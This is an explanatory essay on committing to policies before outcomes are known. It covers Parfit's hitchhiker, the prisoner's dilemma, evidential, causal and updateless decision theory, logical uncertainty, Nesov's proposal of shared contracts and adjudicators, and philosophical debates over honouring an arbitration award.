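# Committing to a contract before its result is known, or deciding afterwards whether to honour it

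## Choosing a policy before the facts are known

Decision theory studies how an agent, such as a person, a firm or a program, should choose when it is unsure what its choice will lead to. In the simplest problems, nothing tries to predict the agent's choice, as when a farmer faces the weather. In harder problems, other agents try to predict what it will do and treat it better or worse accordingly. The agent can therefore benefit from deciding how to act before it learns facts that would tempt it to act differently. People commonly use contracts for this, and Vladimir Nesov, a writer on the forum LessWrong, has applied the idea to computation. In his proposal, several agents let one program influence what they do, and each decides whether to commit to it before anyone knows its output. The proposal draws on a few standard ideas from decision theory and game theory.

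### Actions and policies

Most decision theorists compare options by their expected utility. An outcome's utility is a number for how much the agent wants it, and an act's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, a student reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass the exam or fail it, so he does not study. He has forgotten that studying changes the probability of passing. The weights therefore have to be probabilities *given the act*, and decision theorists disagree about what "given" should mean.

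An action is one thing done on one occasion. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every observation the agent might make. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]* (2026) uses s for the hidden state of the world, o for the agent's observation, a for the action the policy chooses given o, and u(s, a) for the utility of that action in that state.

In an invented example, a farmer will hear a forecast of dry or wet weather, each with probability one half, and can then cut the hay or wait. Waiting is worth 4 whatever the forecast. Cutting is worth 10 on average after a dry forecast and 0 after a wet one. Two observations and two actions make four policies. Always cutting averages 5, always waiting 4, cutting only after a dry forecast 7, and cutting only after a wet forecast 2. A farmer who makes no plan and picks the better action after hearing the forecast also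 averages 7. This is because the expected utility of a policy is a sum with one term for each observation, and the action assigned to one observation appears in no other term, so the farmer can maximise each term separately after hearing the forecast.

That argument assumes that the probabilities of states and observations do not depend on the policy. This is true of the weather but may not be true of other agents' behaviour. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* describes an example called Parfit's hitchhiker. A traveller is lost in the desert and nearly out of water. An entirely selfish driver who is very good at detecting lies offers a lift into town in return for a promise of $1,000 on arrival. No court would enforce the promise, and the traveller values survival at $1,000,000 but does not value keeping promises for its own sake. Once in town, the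 traveller would gain nothing by paying the $1,000. A traveller who will choose the best action on arrival will therefore refuse to pay, and the driver can tell this in the desert and leaves without the traveller.

Suppose the driver reads the traveller's policy correctly with probability p. A traveller whose policy is to pay gets the lift with probability p, and gains $999,000 if he does. A traveller whose policy is to refuse gets it with probability 1 − p, and gains $1,000,000 if he does. Paying is the better policy once p passes roughly 0.5003, so the driver needs to be only slightly more accurate than a coin toss. The farmer's method fails here because the action assigned to "I am in town" changes the probability of ever being in town.

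### The prisoner's dilemma

The best-known conflict between what is good for each agent and what is good for all of them is the prisoner's dilemma. In the story told in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997), a prosecutor holds two bank robbers in separate cells and makes both the same offer. A prisoner who confesses while the other stays silent goes free, and the silent one serves a long sentence. If both confess, both get early parole, and if both stay silent, both get token sentences. Staying silent counts as cooperating (with the accomplice) and confessing as defecting. The usual numbers, as in the New World Encyclopedia's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, are these, with the payoff of the player called Row first:

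| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If Column defects, Row gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is better for Row in both cases (it "dominates"), and the same is true for Column. So both defect and get 1 each, though they would have got 3 each if both had cooperated. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning an outcome where neither player can gain by changing only their own move. The exact numbers don't matter as long as the four payoffs stay in this order.

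A prisoner's dilemma is one-shot when the players meet only once, so neither can reward or punish the other later. It need not involve crime or malice. In another example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bill owns a blue cap and Rose a red one, and each likes the colour of the other's cap better. Each would most like to have both caps, and each must choose whether to keep their own cap or hand it over. An exchange of goods therefore has the structure of the dilemma whenever each side can withhold its own goods.

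### Three ways to evaluate a choice

Suppose now that the two players are psychological twins, who think alike and know it. Neither can communicate with the other.

An evidential decision theorist reads "given the act" as ordinary conditional probability, meaning how likely each outcome is once I learn that I have acted this way. My cooperating is good evidence that my twin cooperates too. If the twin makes the same move as I do with probability q, the table gives cooperation an expected payoff of 3q and defection 5 − 4q, so I should cooperate whenever q is above 5/7, or about 71%.

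A causal decision theorist counts only what the act would bring about. Arbital illustrates the difference between two kinds of conditional with the murder of President Kennedy. If Lee Harvey Oswald did not shoot him, somebody else did, since somebody certainly shot him. It is much less plausible that if Oswald *hadn't* shot him, somebody else *would have*. The causal theorist evaluates acts with the second kind, which holds the past fixed and changes only the act. My twin is in another cell, where my move has no effect. Whatever the probability r that the twin cooperates, defecting yields 1 + 4r and cooperating 3r, so I should defect. In the terms of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, cooperating is "auspicious" but not efficacious, because it is a sign of a good outcome but does nothing to produce one.

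Updateless decision theory goes back to *Towards a New Decision Theory*, a LessWrong post by the programmer Wei Dai (2009). The post describes an AI's decision algorithm that has access to its own source code S and receives an input X containing all its memories and sense data. Every program that calls S with input X will receive the output the algorithm picks, and any program that contains a logical equivalent of S will behave accordingly. The algorithm has a list of programs whose behaviour affects its utility, with a probability for each, and returns the output with the highest expected utility across them. Receiving X does not change those probabilities. The algorithm can ignore a program that never gives it X and is unaffected by its answer to X. But if a program that never gives it X contains somebody who predicts that answer, the algorithm must still count the program at its full probability.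 Dai's first example, counterfactual mugging, depends on a prediction of this kind. Twins who run the same program on the same input can only get 3 each or 1 each, so the program cooperates.

Dai's algorithm still uses evidence. In another of the post's examples, it must predict the colour of each ball drawn from an urn with five red and five white balls. The output that scores best over all possible orders of drawing is the share of red among the remaining balls, which matches the result from Bayes' theorem. In 2010 Dai revised the procedure to pick the whole policy at once, because two copies that receive different inputs and benefit only if they act differently cannot reliably do so when each optimises only its own output. In its later form, the view is that an agent should follow the policy that is best by its prior, the probabilities it held before observing anything, even after its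 observations have ruled out some of the cases for which it chose that policy.

Evidential and causal theorists disagree about the twin prisoner's dilemma, but Arbital points out that both refuse to pay in Parfit's hitchhiker once they have arrived. The causal theorist refuses because paying cannot cause a rescue that has already happened. The evidential theorist is already certain of the rescue, so refusing would be evidence only that the driver had misread their face. The updateless agent pays, because a policy of paying on arrival gets travellers out of the desert.

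Causal theorists can reply that it can be rational to cultivate a disposition beforehand to pass up a sure gain, and still irrational to pass it up when the time comes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives this reply for a related problem, in which a predictor rewards people it expects to pass up the gain. On this view, a sensible hitchhiker in the desert would take a pill that guaranteed they would pay in town, but paying would still be a mistake. The position is consistent, but it means the causal theorist needs a pill, or something that has the same effect, wherever the updateless agent needs only to have seen which policy was best.

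### Uncertainty about what logic has already settled

To know what follows from a given output, the algorithm in Dai's procedure would have to work out how every program on its list runs, which no real agent can do. Dai therefore assumes a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that supplies the probabilities, and acknowledges that how to handle this uncertainty is an open problem.

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about facts that logic already settles, such as the output of a program nobody has run yet. *Embedded Agency* (2019) defines it as uncertainty about the consequences of one's own beliefs. For example, somebody who has not calculated the 87,653rd digit of pi might sensibly give one chance in ten to its being a 7. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) contrasts such a digit with a coin toss that one did not see, because one can work out the digit by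 thinking alone but would need a new observation to learn how the coin fell.

An ideal reasoner in standard probability theory has no uncertainty of this kind. By the laws of probability, if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the digit is a 7. Then "the digit is a 7" is a truth of arithmetic, so every statement implies it, including "1 + 1 = 2". The reasoner is certain that 1 + 1 = 2, and so must be certain that the digit is a 7. If the digit is something else, the same argument makes the reasoner certain that it is not a 7. Anyone who answers "ten per cent" therefore violates the laws of probability, although it is hard to see what better answer a person without a computer could give.

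The classical defence of those rules is that anyone who breaks them is open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that together guarantee a loss. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) observe that this standard is too strict, because a bookmaker who has calculated the digit can always beat a customer who has not. Immunity to every Dutch book, as the statistician Bruno de Finetti defined it, therefore requires knowing all of logic. They instead treat probabilities as prices and require only that no efficiently computable trading strategy can earn unlimited profit from those prices while risking a limited loss. They prove that some computable procedure meets this requirement. If late digits of pi are hard to predict, the procedure also learns to assign a probability of about 10% to a distant digit being 7. They describe the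 result as impractical, since their algorithm uses its resources inefficiently and comes with poor guarantees about how soon its probabilities become good.

People already estimate the value of deals whose results they don't yet know. For example, before running a program that will return either 0 or 1, a reasoner can assign a probability to each output and calculate the expected value of a deal that depends on the output.

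### Binding, credible and known

Both players in the prisoner's dilemma would gladly sign an agreement to cooperate. But the dilemma is usually stated as a non-cooperative game, meaning one in which the players cannot make binding agreements.

A commitment is binding if the party that made it cannot later break it, or would lose more than it gained by breaking it. Suppose both players sign an agreement under which a defector forfeits 3 points (another invented figure). Defecting against a cooperator now yields 2 instead of 5, and defecting against a defector yields −2 instead of 1. Cooperating still yields 3 and 0 respectively, so it is now the dominant move. Any penalty above 2 would have the same effect. Both players have to sign, because if only Row were bound, Row would cooperate, and Column would defect and collect 5.

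A commitment is credible if the other party has good reason to expect its maker to carry it out, and it is known if the other party has learned of it in time to act on it. The hitchhiker case shows that both properties are separate from whether the commitment is binding. A traveller who is certain to pay, but whose face the driver cannot read, has a binding commitment that is not credible, and is left in the desert. A gifted liar makes a credible promise that is not binding and gets the ride without paying, which is why the story makes the driver so good at detecting lies. If the driver goes past without stopping, even the firmest resolve to pay has no effect, because the driver never learns of it.

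Suppose two parties agree to act on a program's output, each accepting because the deal looks good on the probabilities it can assign beforehand. The output turns out to be bad for one of them. It was already logically determined when they agreed, and only their knowledge of it has changed. The losing party may be physically able to walk away. But if it was always going to walk away from a bad result, the other party never had a commitment to rely on, and might have refused the deal had it known. A causal theorist can grant all this and still hold that walking away is a fresh choice, to be made on its own merits. On the updateless view, the losing party settled whether to honour the contract when it chose its policy, before the result was known.

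## Two agents who defer to one computation

In Parfit's hitchhiker, only the traveller has a promise to keep, and the driver can tell from his face whether he will keep it. Nesov's proposal is for cases where both sides have a commitment to keep and neither can easily tell whether the other will. He has described it mostly in comments on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, a related site for technical work on AI, and some parts are more definite than others.

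### What the agents share

Suppose two agents, A and B, could both gain by coordinating. If B is about as complicated as A, A doesn't have enough computing power to predict B by simulating it. If both try to simulate each other, neither finishes, because A's simulation of B contains B's simulation of A, which contains another simulation of B, and so on. The essay *acausal normalcy* recommends that the agents instead write out arguments or proofs about each other, since two arguments can refer to each other without this regress. Nesov instead proposes a contract in the form of a single computation, C. A and B both look at the results of C and let them influence part of what they do.

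C can be far smaller than A or B, so each agent can understand C completely without understanding the other agent, or even itself. Nesov's everyday examples are laws, social norms and moral principles. A rule against lying doesn't affect most of a person's behaviour, but it works the same way in everyone who accepts it, so strangers can rely on it without knowing much else about each other.

Nesov lets the agents decide how much influence to give the contract based on its general properties, such as what it covers, how it weighs the parties' interests and how much it can require of them. But that influence must not depend on the contract's result. If A followed C only when the result suited A, B could know everything about C and still not know what A would do. B would then have to predict A, which C was supposed to make unnecessary.

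A contract can be as simple as a program that prints a name. Nesov calls a contract an adjudicator when it is itself an agent that knows something about the situations of the agents it serves and works out what each should do. Its knowledge can be rough, and its values may differ from those of A and B. Because the same computation runs in both A's and B's positions, an adjudicator can choose one plan for the two together, much as an updateless agent chooses one policy for everything it might observe.

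Nesov also sketches how A changes when it commits to an adjudicator C. A becomes a combined system P(C), where P is the policy by which A gives C influence, and A commits by making the equation A = P(C) true. P might, for instance, let C direct A's spending up to some limit and nothing else. C has to know something about P without first observing A, because the copy of C that runs inside B must also take A's spending into account. A can then affect B without predicting it, because A's choice of P changes what C can achieve through A, and C considers this when deciding what to do through B. The two agents may not need identical programs. Each could build its own small delegate, so long as the delegates were designed to coordinate.

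### Copies and strangers

Nesov had earlier criticised UDT for achieving coordination too easily. He sees UDT as an attempt to solve two problems: how instances of an agent can coordinate when they face different circumstances, and how an agent can keep caring about possibilities that its observations have ruled out. He thinks its approach to coordination is wrong because it resembles getting cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma by making the players identical.

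Even instances of one agent may not be identical enough to defer to the same computation. If one has more time to compute than another, their decision procedures can diverge, and they may also be working on different problems. Nesov suggested that the instances should share a fixed definition of their values, while their decision procedures should be free to differ and to coordinate as unrelated agents would. He said we already know that unrelated agents can cooperate. A commenter replied that this might be possible, but that they did not see how anybody knew it. Nesov admitted that he was thoroughly confused about how to define values that would work this way.

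An example in the introductory article *Acausal Trade* shows what a contract could add to similarity between agents. Twenty players who cannot communicate and do not know each other's identities may each ask for a billion-dollar prize, but a player gets it only if no one else asks. Players who expect the others to reason as they do should each ask with probability one in twenty, which gives about a 38% chance that exactly one asks. According to the article, the philosopher Gary Drescher's development of the idea also relies on the agents being identical or at least similar.

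Suppose instead that the players had a numbered list of themselves and all followed a program that picks one number. Somebody would then certainly get the prize. The program can give different instructions to players who reason in exactly the same way. It would also be easy to obey, because a player who wasn't picked would gain nothing by asking for the prize and would only spoil it. Obeying is harder when the result requires somebody to give something up.

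### A contract under which one side pays

In a constructed example, a program will print the name of one of two agents, A or B. Neither agent has run it, and both give each name a probability of 1/2. The agent whose name it prints must pay 4, and the other agent then gains 10.

If both agents commit before they know the result, each is equally likely to pay 4 or gain 10, so each has an expected gain of ½ × (−4) + ½ × 10 = 3.

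Now suppose each agent waits for the result before deciding whether to honour the contract. The agent the program names can pay and lose 4, or refuse and lose nothing, so it refuses. The other agent is willing to honour the contract but has nothing to pay. Both get 0, whichever agent the program names.

Finally, suppose A commits and B does not. A pays when the program names A, and gets nothing when it names B. A therefore expects −2, while B expects 5. With A's expected payoff first, the full table is:

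| | B commits | B honours case by case |
|---|---|---|
| **A commits** | 3, 3 | −2, 5 |
| **A honours case by case** | 5, −2 | 0, 0 |

Committing prevents an agent from refusing once the result is known. A committed agent does not weigh −4 against 0 after an unfavourable result, because it made its decision while the prospect was still worth 3. This is the part of Nesov's claim that the example supports. Agents who keep the right to refuse lose the whole value of the contract, even if both sincerely liked the deal beforehand.

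But the table is itself a prisoner's dilemma, with committing in the place of cooperating. Whatever B does, committing lowers A's expected payoff by 2, and the benefit goes to B. More generally, if the payment is c and the gain is g, a lone hold-out expects g/2, two committed agents expect (g − c)/2 each, two uncommitted agents get 0, and a lone committer expects −c/2. These payoffs run from highest to lowest whenever g > c > 0. Any contract of this form worth having therefore gives each side a reason to let only the other side sign.

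An agent can still have good reason to commit if its own commitment is evidence about the other's. Committing lowers A's payoff by 2, and B's commitment raises it by 5. An evidential theorist would say that A should commit if doing so raises the probability that B commits by more than 40 percentage points. Twins who run the same program easily exceed that threshold. A causal theorist will commit only if B can learn of the commitment and respond to it, or if something punishes agents that don't commit. For two strangers, whether to commit depends on how each could find out what the other will do.

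### The unreachable donor

The LessWrong user weightt-an pressed Nesov on this in a thread about acausal trade. Acausal trade is an exchange between parties who cannot affect or contact each other and who act only on what they can work out about each other. Weightt-an thought such trade would most likely fail because neither party could establish that the other's decision depended on its own.

The critic's first example has the same structure as the payment contract. You and a distant party each have an opportunity that suits the other's goals better than your own, and using it for your own goals is only half as efficient. If you both serve each other's goals, each gets 1, and if you both serve your own, each gets 0.5. If one party serves the other's goals while the other only pretends to reciprocate, the pretender gets 1.5 and its partner gets nothing. With these payoffs, you should serve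 the other party's goals only if doing so raises the probability that they serve yours by more than 50 percentage points. The critic added that both parties have an incentive to mislead each other.

Nesov answered with his account of small contracts, and the critic asked him to apply it to a specific case. In the distant future, civilisation has begun to split into regions that can no longer affect each other. You learn that a region that split off before you were born contains a very reliable predictor, usually called Omega in these puzzles. Omega will give $1 million to charity if you burn $1,000, and only $1,000 if you don't. You care about charity. Should you burn the money?

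According to Nesov, you should burn the money, and the contract is the fact that Omega exists and that you know about it. You can conclude from this fact that burning the money is best, and the same fact leads Omega to make the large donation. You and Omega should both let the fact influence you before working out what follows from it. Nesov conceded that talk of contracts does not help much here. He thought it more useful when the contract is more like an agent and has to examine a situation and think about what to do.

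The numbers also make the donor an easy case. Burning the money costs $1,000 and could add $999,000 to what the charity receives. If you value a dollar in the charity's hands as much as one in your own, burning it is worthwhile if this raises the probability of the large gift by more than about 0.1 percentage points, compared with the 40 needed for the payment contract. In real life, with a threshold this low, you would also have to ask whether some other unreachable donor might be rewarding people who keep their money. The example avoids that question, and with it the difficulty the critic raised, by stipulating that you know about Omega.

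The critic then asked how you could know that a giant, messy agent will follow the contract, rather than ignore it while you waste your resources on it. People who deal with each other repeatedly can inspect the contract the other side has proposed, or the program it has sent to negotiate for it, before they go any further. Agents in regions that cannot communicate have no such opportunity. The critic also argued that it would not help for the large agent to create a small, understandable one and give it some power, because the small agent would depend on the large one and its offers would be just as hard to judge.

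Nesov replied that what a small computation does doesn't depend on the agent that runs it. The sum 23 + 17 is 40 no matter who works it out or why. This answers the worry about the small agent, since B cannot change C's output without swapping C for a different program, but it doesn't answer the question about following the contract. Nesov says in the same reply that an agent's reasons for running a computation determine whether the computation has any influence, and the critic wanted to know whether it would have any. In the payment example, B can agree that the program printed "B" and still keep its 4. B could also run several such programs in private and propose one that prints "A". Everything Nesov says about computations would still be true, but A would be certain to lose 4.

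Nesov also replied that the contract itself should determine who follows it. If you learn something about the other party that the contract cannot determine, the contract cannot use it to coordinate you both, so your part is just to follow it. The contract also doesn't need to analyse a particular giant agent. It may be enough to determine how many agents of the relevant kind follow the contract. Nesov compares this to an assurance contract, a pledge that takes effect only once enough people have made it.

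This reply partly answers the objection. Suppose an adjudicator runs the payment scheme among many pairs of agents and estimates that a share f of them have committed. A committed agent with a random partner expects 5f − 2, which is positive only if f is above 40%. Below that level, the adjudicator should ask nobody to pay, so that its followers get 0 instead of each losing close to 2 when hardly anyone else has joined. Above that level, agents who stay out expect 5f, which is still 2 more than the followers get. To remove that advantage, the adjudicator would have to deny the benefit to a particular B that had not committed, so it would need to know whether B had committed. Programs that can read each other's code may be able to sign on condition that the other signs, but an adjudicator dealing with an unreachable region has only the information about B that A can give it.

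Even when one agent can inspect another, what it finds can be weak evidence of what the other will do. In AXRP's *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), a podcast interview, the host Daniel Filan describes a prisoner's dilemma tournament between programs that could read each other's code. Many entrants looked for a piece of text that meant "I will cooperate with you", cooperated if they found it and defected otherwise. A program could contain that text and still defect. Filan doubted that the strategy quite made sense on reflection, though he thought such tricks might be better than nothing for a program that cannot do much computing.

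Nesov's remaining reply was that an agent should give some influence to many contracts at once instead of staking everything on one, just as many of a language model's internal circuits influence the next word. This makes it more likely that two agents who have never met will have some contract in common. It also limits the loss from any single bad contract, but it does not reduce the average loss from committing alone. An agent that divides the same stakes equally among ten payment contracts still loses 2 on average if nobody else follows any of them.

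The critic finally objected that all this was too abstract, and that a general theory should grow out of particular cases that it neatly resolves. The complaint is fair for the payment contract, because none of the replies gives A a reason to expect B to commit, and without one A still faces the −2. Nesov nearly conceded this in another discussion, where a commenter suspected that contracts could only help agents who were already fairly nice to each other. He answered that contracts are a way of framing what coordination might look like once agents have established it, and that a theory of coordination still has to explain how they should establish it.

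### Following the advice of a third party

That discussion began with a similar idea from Richard Ngo, an AI researcher. He was thinking of situations more complicated than a prisoner's dilemma. In these, A and B each take a long series of actions and have many chances to gain a subtle advantage at the other's expense, too many to list in an agreement. Ngo suggested that each instead agree to follow the advice of a person Z if the other does too. Z should be somebody both of them trust to be moral, neutral and competent. If a way of cheating turns up that neither of them had foreseen, Z will advise against it. They do not need to contact Z, since each can work out what Z would say.

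In the terms used here, Z is an adjudicator, and an agent that consults Z but reserves the right to ignore unwelcome advice is honouring case by case. Having a person as Z adds a risk, because A and B must each imagine Z's advice and may each imagine advice that favours their own side. Nesov's reply suggests a remedy. He thought an important case was one in which Z is quite unlike A and B, and possibly much smaller and more legible. Such a Z could still be an agent, and could eventually grow more capable than A and B were when they formulated it. They would have to design it so that its instances near A and near B stayed in touch and did not drift into two separate advisers. A short program leaves less room for self-serving interpretation than an imagined person does, but until it has grown it may offer less guidance on a trick that nobody foresaw.

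If A and B can hardly communicate, they also have to choose the same Z independently. Ngo suggests using a Schelling point, an option that people settle on without discussion because it stands out. For example, two people who lose each other in a city might both go to the main station. He would accept a worse adviser if it were a more obvious choice. For two followers of the same religion, its central figure is an obvious choice. Followers of different religions might adopt whatever compromise their two central figures would have reached, so Z can also be a group.

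UDT is a special case of this scheme. A and B keep forgetting information until neither knows which of the two it is, and then follow the advice they would give from that position. If they are later versions of one agent, the natural choice of Z is the last version they have in common. If the two parties to the payment contract forgot which of them was which and whom the program had named, they would want the named agent to pay, since 3 is better than 0. Strangers have no common past self, so they would also have to agree on what to forget, and B would do better still if only A forgot.

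Nesov suggests that agents who cannot communicate might find the same contracts in their priors. For example, if two agents initially give more weight to simpler programs, both may come across the same simple program as a candidate. The practical difficulty he sees is that the contract has to analyze its followers' possible situations in enough detail to coordinate them, and each follower has to be able to trace that analysis as far as the conclusion for its own situation.

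In another exchange with Nesov, Ngo half-seriously called the idea "Buddha Decision Theory". Under it, he would obey every commitment the Buddha would have made for him if told of his situation. He acknowledged that the Buddha would sometimes make commitments that served the Buddha's interests rather than Ngo's. Ngo would also find it harder to cooperate with copies of himself who had not thought of the idea, because for them a past self is the more obvious choice to defer to, but he might find it easier to cooperate with other people who had also chosen the Buddha.

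Ngo then tried to turn this into a procedure for the prisoner's dilemma. A and B have a list of possible advisers, and each must commit to one. For each adviser, A estimates whom B would commit to, given that A commits to this one, then picks the adviser with the highest expected value. Ngo thought the difference between this and making the same estimate about plain actions, such as cooperating and defecting, was practical. It is very hard to judge how one agent's detailed actions correlate with another's, and it may be easier to judge how their broad commitments do. For the payment contract, this means A may find it easier to tell whether its own commitment raises the probability of B's by 40 points than to predict whether B will pay when payment is due. Nesov noted that agents choosing between programs do not know in advance what those programs will do, and that the programs may in turn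 reason about the agents. He said it was hard to find clear arguments that any particular desirable outcome would result.

The Alignment Forum post that prompted Nesov's description of adjudicators gives a further reason for caution. In its example, Alice considers a commitment that she hopes will encourage Bob to cooperate. Using her rules of thumb about programs like his, she predicts that he would react badly, so she does not commit. Bob, using his own rules of thumb, predicts that he would have reciprocated. Because Alice never commits, neither prediction is tested, and both agents can go on making the same mistake with other partners. Even a commitment that Alice has designed to be legible is easy to predict only by her standards, and Bob may read it differently. The post considers having agents occasionally try cooperation at random to find out when it works, but random moves can also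 disrupt cooperation that was already working.

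## The losing party to an arbitration

In an arbitration, two people with a dispute choose a human adjudicator, the arbitrator, and agree beforehand to accept the arbitrator's decision, called the award. They can usually meet and talk, so each can judge whether the other means to comply more easily than strangers who cannot contact each other could. They still face the question of why the loser should comply if there is no penalty for refusing.

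Suppose Ana and Ben are closing a shop they ran together, and each claims the $10,000 left in its account. The bank will release the money if both sign a form or if a court orders it. A court case would cost each of them $3,000 and give each an even chance of winning the money, so each would expect to gain $2,000. A retired judge offers to arbitrate for free. Each again has an even chance of winning, so each expects $5,000 if both will accept the award. The judge awards the money to Ben. Nobody will punish Ana if she refuses to sign, and the court will ignore the award. She gets nothing if she signs, but can expect to gain $2,000 if she refuses and goes to court.

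If both would refuse to sign after losing, they end up in court whoever wins, and the arbitration was a waste of time. If only Ana would sign after losing, she expects $1,000 from the arrangement and Ben expects $6,000. The payoffs are ranked as in the payment contract, so agreeing to arbitrate is again a prisoner's dilemma. But suppose Ben was sincere and would have signed if he had lost. Then Ana got the fair chance at the money that she bargained for, and the only open question is what she should do now that she has lost.

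Arbitrators have often had more than the loser's conscience to make their decisions stick. *Arbitration in Anarchy* (2020) discusses a scene from the story of Achilles in which a judge tries to settle a dispute in front of a crowd, and two bars of gold will go to whoever gives the straightest verdict. The crowd discourages the loser from ignoring the decision, a pressure Ana doesn't face.

### A reason that takes the place of others

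The legal philosopher Joseph Raz used arbitration to explain authority in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). According to Raz, Ana should sign because the arbitrator decided against her, which is a different kind of reason from the ones she and Ben argued about. Himma's *Just cause you're smarter than me doesn't give you a right to tell me what to do* sets out two conditions that Raz placed on such decisions. The decisions should reflect reasons that already apply to the people they bind, and they must be able to replace those reasons when the people decide what to do.

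Suppose Ana worked longer hours in the shop and Ben put in more of the money. These are ordinary reasons for giving the $10,000 to one or the other. The arbitrator's job is to weigh them, and the award sums them up. If Ana then weighs the award alongside her long hours, she counts the hours twice. If she ignores the award and weighs everything again, she is back where she started, because she and Ben went to an arbitrator when they couldn't agree on how the reasons balanced. The award can settle their dispute only if it binds them even when they disagree with it.

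Raz calls a reason that works in this way an exclusionary reason. Moore (2023), in *Requiem for a Concept*, defines it as a reason not to act for certain other reasons. Raz contrasts it with the reasons that requests and threats create. If a friend asks Ana for a lift, she has a new reason to drive, but she may weigh it against her plans for the evening. If a robber threatens her, she may weigh the harm he threatens against what he wants. After an award, she may no longer act on the reasons the arbitrator has weighed. She may still think about them and tell everybody that the arbitrator got it wrong.

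Raz thought that the loser's duty to obey had exceptions. Either party may disregard the award if the arbitrator took a bribe or was drunk while considering the case, or if important new evidence unexpectedly turns up. The award also displaces only the reasons it was meant to settle. It does not affect whether Ana should miss the appointment at the bank to take an injured child to hospital.

These limits are mostly consistent with committing in advance. Ana and Ben would both have agreed beforehand to an exception for bribery, because neither knew which of them a bribe would favour, and the exception hardly changes the expected $5,000 for each of them. They could not have agreed to an exception for awards that the loser thinks are mistaken, because losers usually think so. New evidence is harder to classify, because it can be a good reason to reopen a case, but only the loser has a motive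 to look for it. Two careful people would therefore settle beforehand how strong it has to be.

Raz also has to explain why the award gives Ana a reason at all. His general test for authority is whether people would do better, by the reasons that already apply to them, if they followed somebody's decisions instead of their own judgment. An arbitrator with no stake in the shop may well be a better judge of who deserves the money than either owner. If Ana wants the right person to have it, the arbitrator passes the test and she should sign. If she only wants the money, a fair-minded arbitrator doesn't help her get it, and only her promise to Ben still binds her.

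Moore doubts that a person's own earlier decisions create new reasons for action. He thinks a past decision is like a forecast of rain, which leaves the reasons for and against a picnic as they were and only shows which of them will apply that day. A person may do well to stick to a decision because they were thinking more clearly when they made it, because deciding again would be too much trouble, or because others have relied on it. Moore exempts arbitrators' decisions from this argument, but adds that one might view vows and even promises as he views past decisions. If Ana's promise is only evidence about what she should do, it is weak evidence now, because she knows exactly what she will lose by signing. Of Moore's reasons for sticking to a decision, only reliance clearly still counts, if Ben has acted on her word.

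### Useful dispositions and irrational acts

Perhaps Ana's reason to sign comes from before the arbitration. Being someone who would sign after losing benefited her then, since Ben might otherwise have gone straight to court. But Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that a disposition can benefit someone without making it rational to act on it.

Parfit was examining the self-interest theory, under which it is rational for each person to do whatever will be best for himself. In his example, I make a threat when I say that, unless you comply, I will do something that would be worse for both of us. A threat-fulfiller always carries out his threats, and a threat-ignorer never gives in to threats. Parfit assumes that people are transparent, meaning that they can't deceive each other about their dispositions, and that apart from these two dispositions they never do what they believe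 will be worse for themselves.

In "My Slavery", two such people share a desert island. One turns himself into a threat-fulfiller and forces the other to work for him by threatening to set off a bomb that could destroy the island. The slave can't escape by killing him, because the bomb goes off unless he regularly dials a secret number. But the slave can make himself a threat-ignorer. The master will see the change, and he would gain nothing by threatening someone certain to ignore him. The master might still threaten him, but the risk is small. Since the slave's life is barely worth living, the self-interest theory implies that he should take the risk. Parfit adds that the slave may be able to make this change only by coming to believe that ignoring threats is always rational.

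The change works, and the slave is free. Then one day the master forgets about the change. He sees the other man pick a coconut and demands it, threatening as usual to blow them both up. The former slave knows the master will do it but still refuses, and both men die.

Parfit thinks that the refusal was irrational, because it was disastrous for the man who refused and better for nobody. He allows that the man was "rationally irrational", since he acted on a belief that it had been rational to acquire. But Parfit rejects the principle that if it is rational to make yourself believe that an act is rational, then the act is rational, because a belief can be worth having and still be false. The self-interest theory can't support the belief either. If it is rational to ignore a threat even when doing so is disastrous, the self-interest theory is false, and a belief isn't true just because a false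 theory implies that we should acquire it. He draws the same conclusion about keeping promises when doing so is worse for us.

Applied to Ana, the argument is that she was right to become a person who signs, but that signing is still a mistake. Her case differs from that of the former slave, who dies because of a lapse that he had good reason to think unlikely. Ana knew from the start that she had an even chance of losing, and she accepted the cost of signing to get a $5,000 prospect. This makes signing look more sensible than dying over a coconut, but it doesn't show that the principle Parfit rejects is true. It might give her a different kind of reason to sign. Parfit allows that there may be other grounds for thinking it rational to keep promises, and denies only that the usefulness of the belief is one.

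### Carrying out a plan one was right to adopt

David Gauthier, a philosopher who tried to derive morality from rational bargaining, offered a ground of this sort in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He described a "constrained maximiser", who keeps agreements with people likely to keep theirs, even when breaking them would be more beneficial. People can judge one another's dispositions better than chance, though not perfectly, so they let constrained maximisers into beneficial agreements and exclude others. Gauthier then argued that a choice is rational if it expresses a disposition that is rational to have. On this account Ana should sign. Parfit would say that Gauthier has assumed the step in dispute. Gauthier defended the step by arguing that rationality is supposed to help people do well, and that people who reconsider at every opportunity predictably do worse. Parfit accepted that people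 who always try to do what is best for themselves may do worse as a result, but he denied that this makes the self-interest theory false.

Gauthier later narrowed his view in "Assure and Threaten" (1994), where he held that a person should carry out a plan only while they can expect doing so to leave them better off than if they had never adopted it. Parfit's hitchhiker passes this test, because reaching town and paying $1,000 is much better than dying in the desert. The man with the coconut fails it, so Gauthier's later view does not require him to die. But on a strict reading, Ana fails it too. If she had never agreed to arbitrate, she would have gone to court and expected $2,000, whereas signing leaves her with nothing. The test supports keeping a promise when the person who made it is still better off after keeping it. It gives less support to keeping an agreement to gamble, because somebody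 has to lose.

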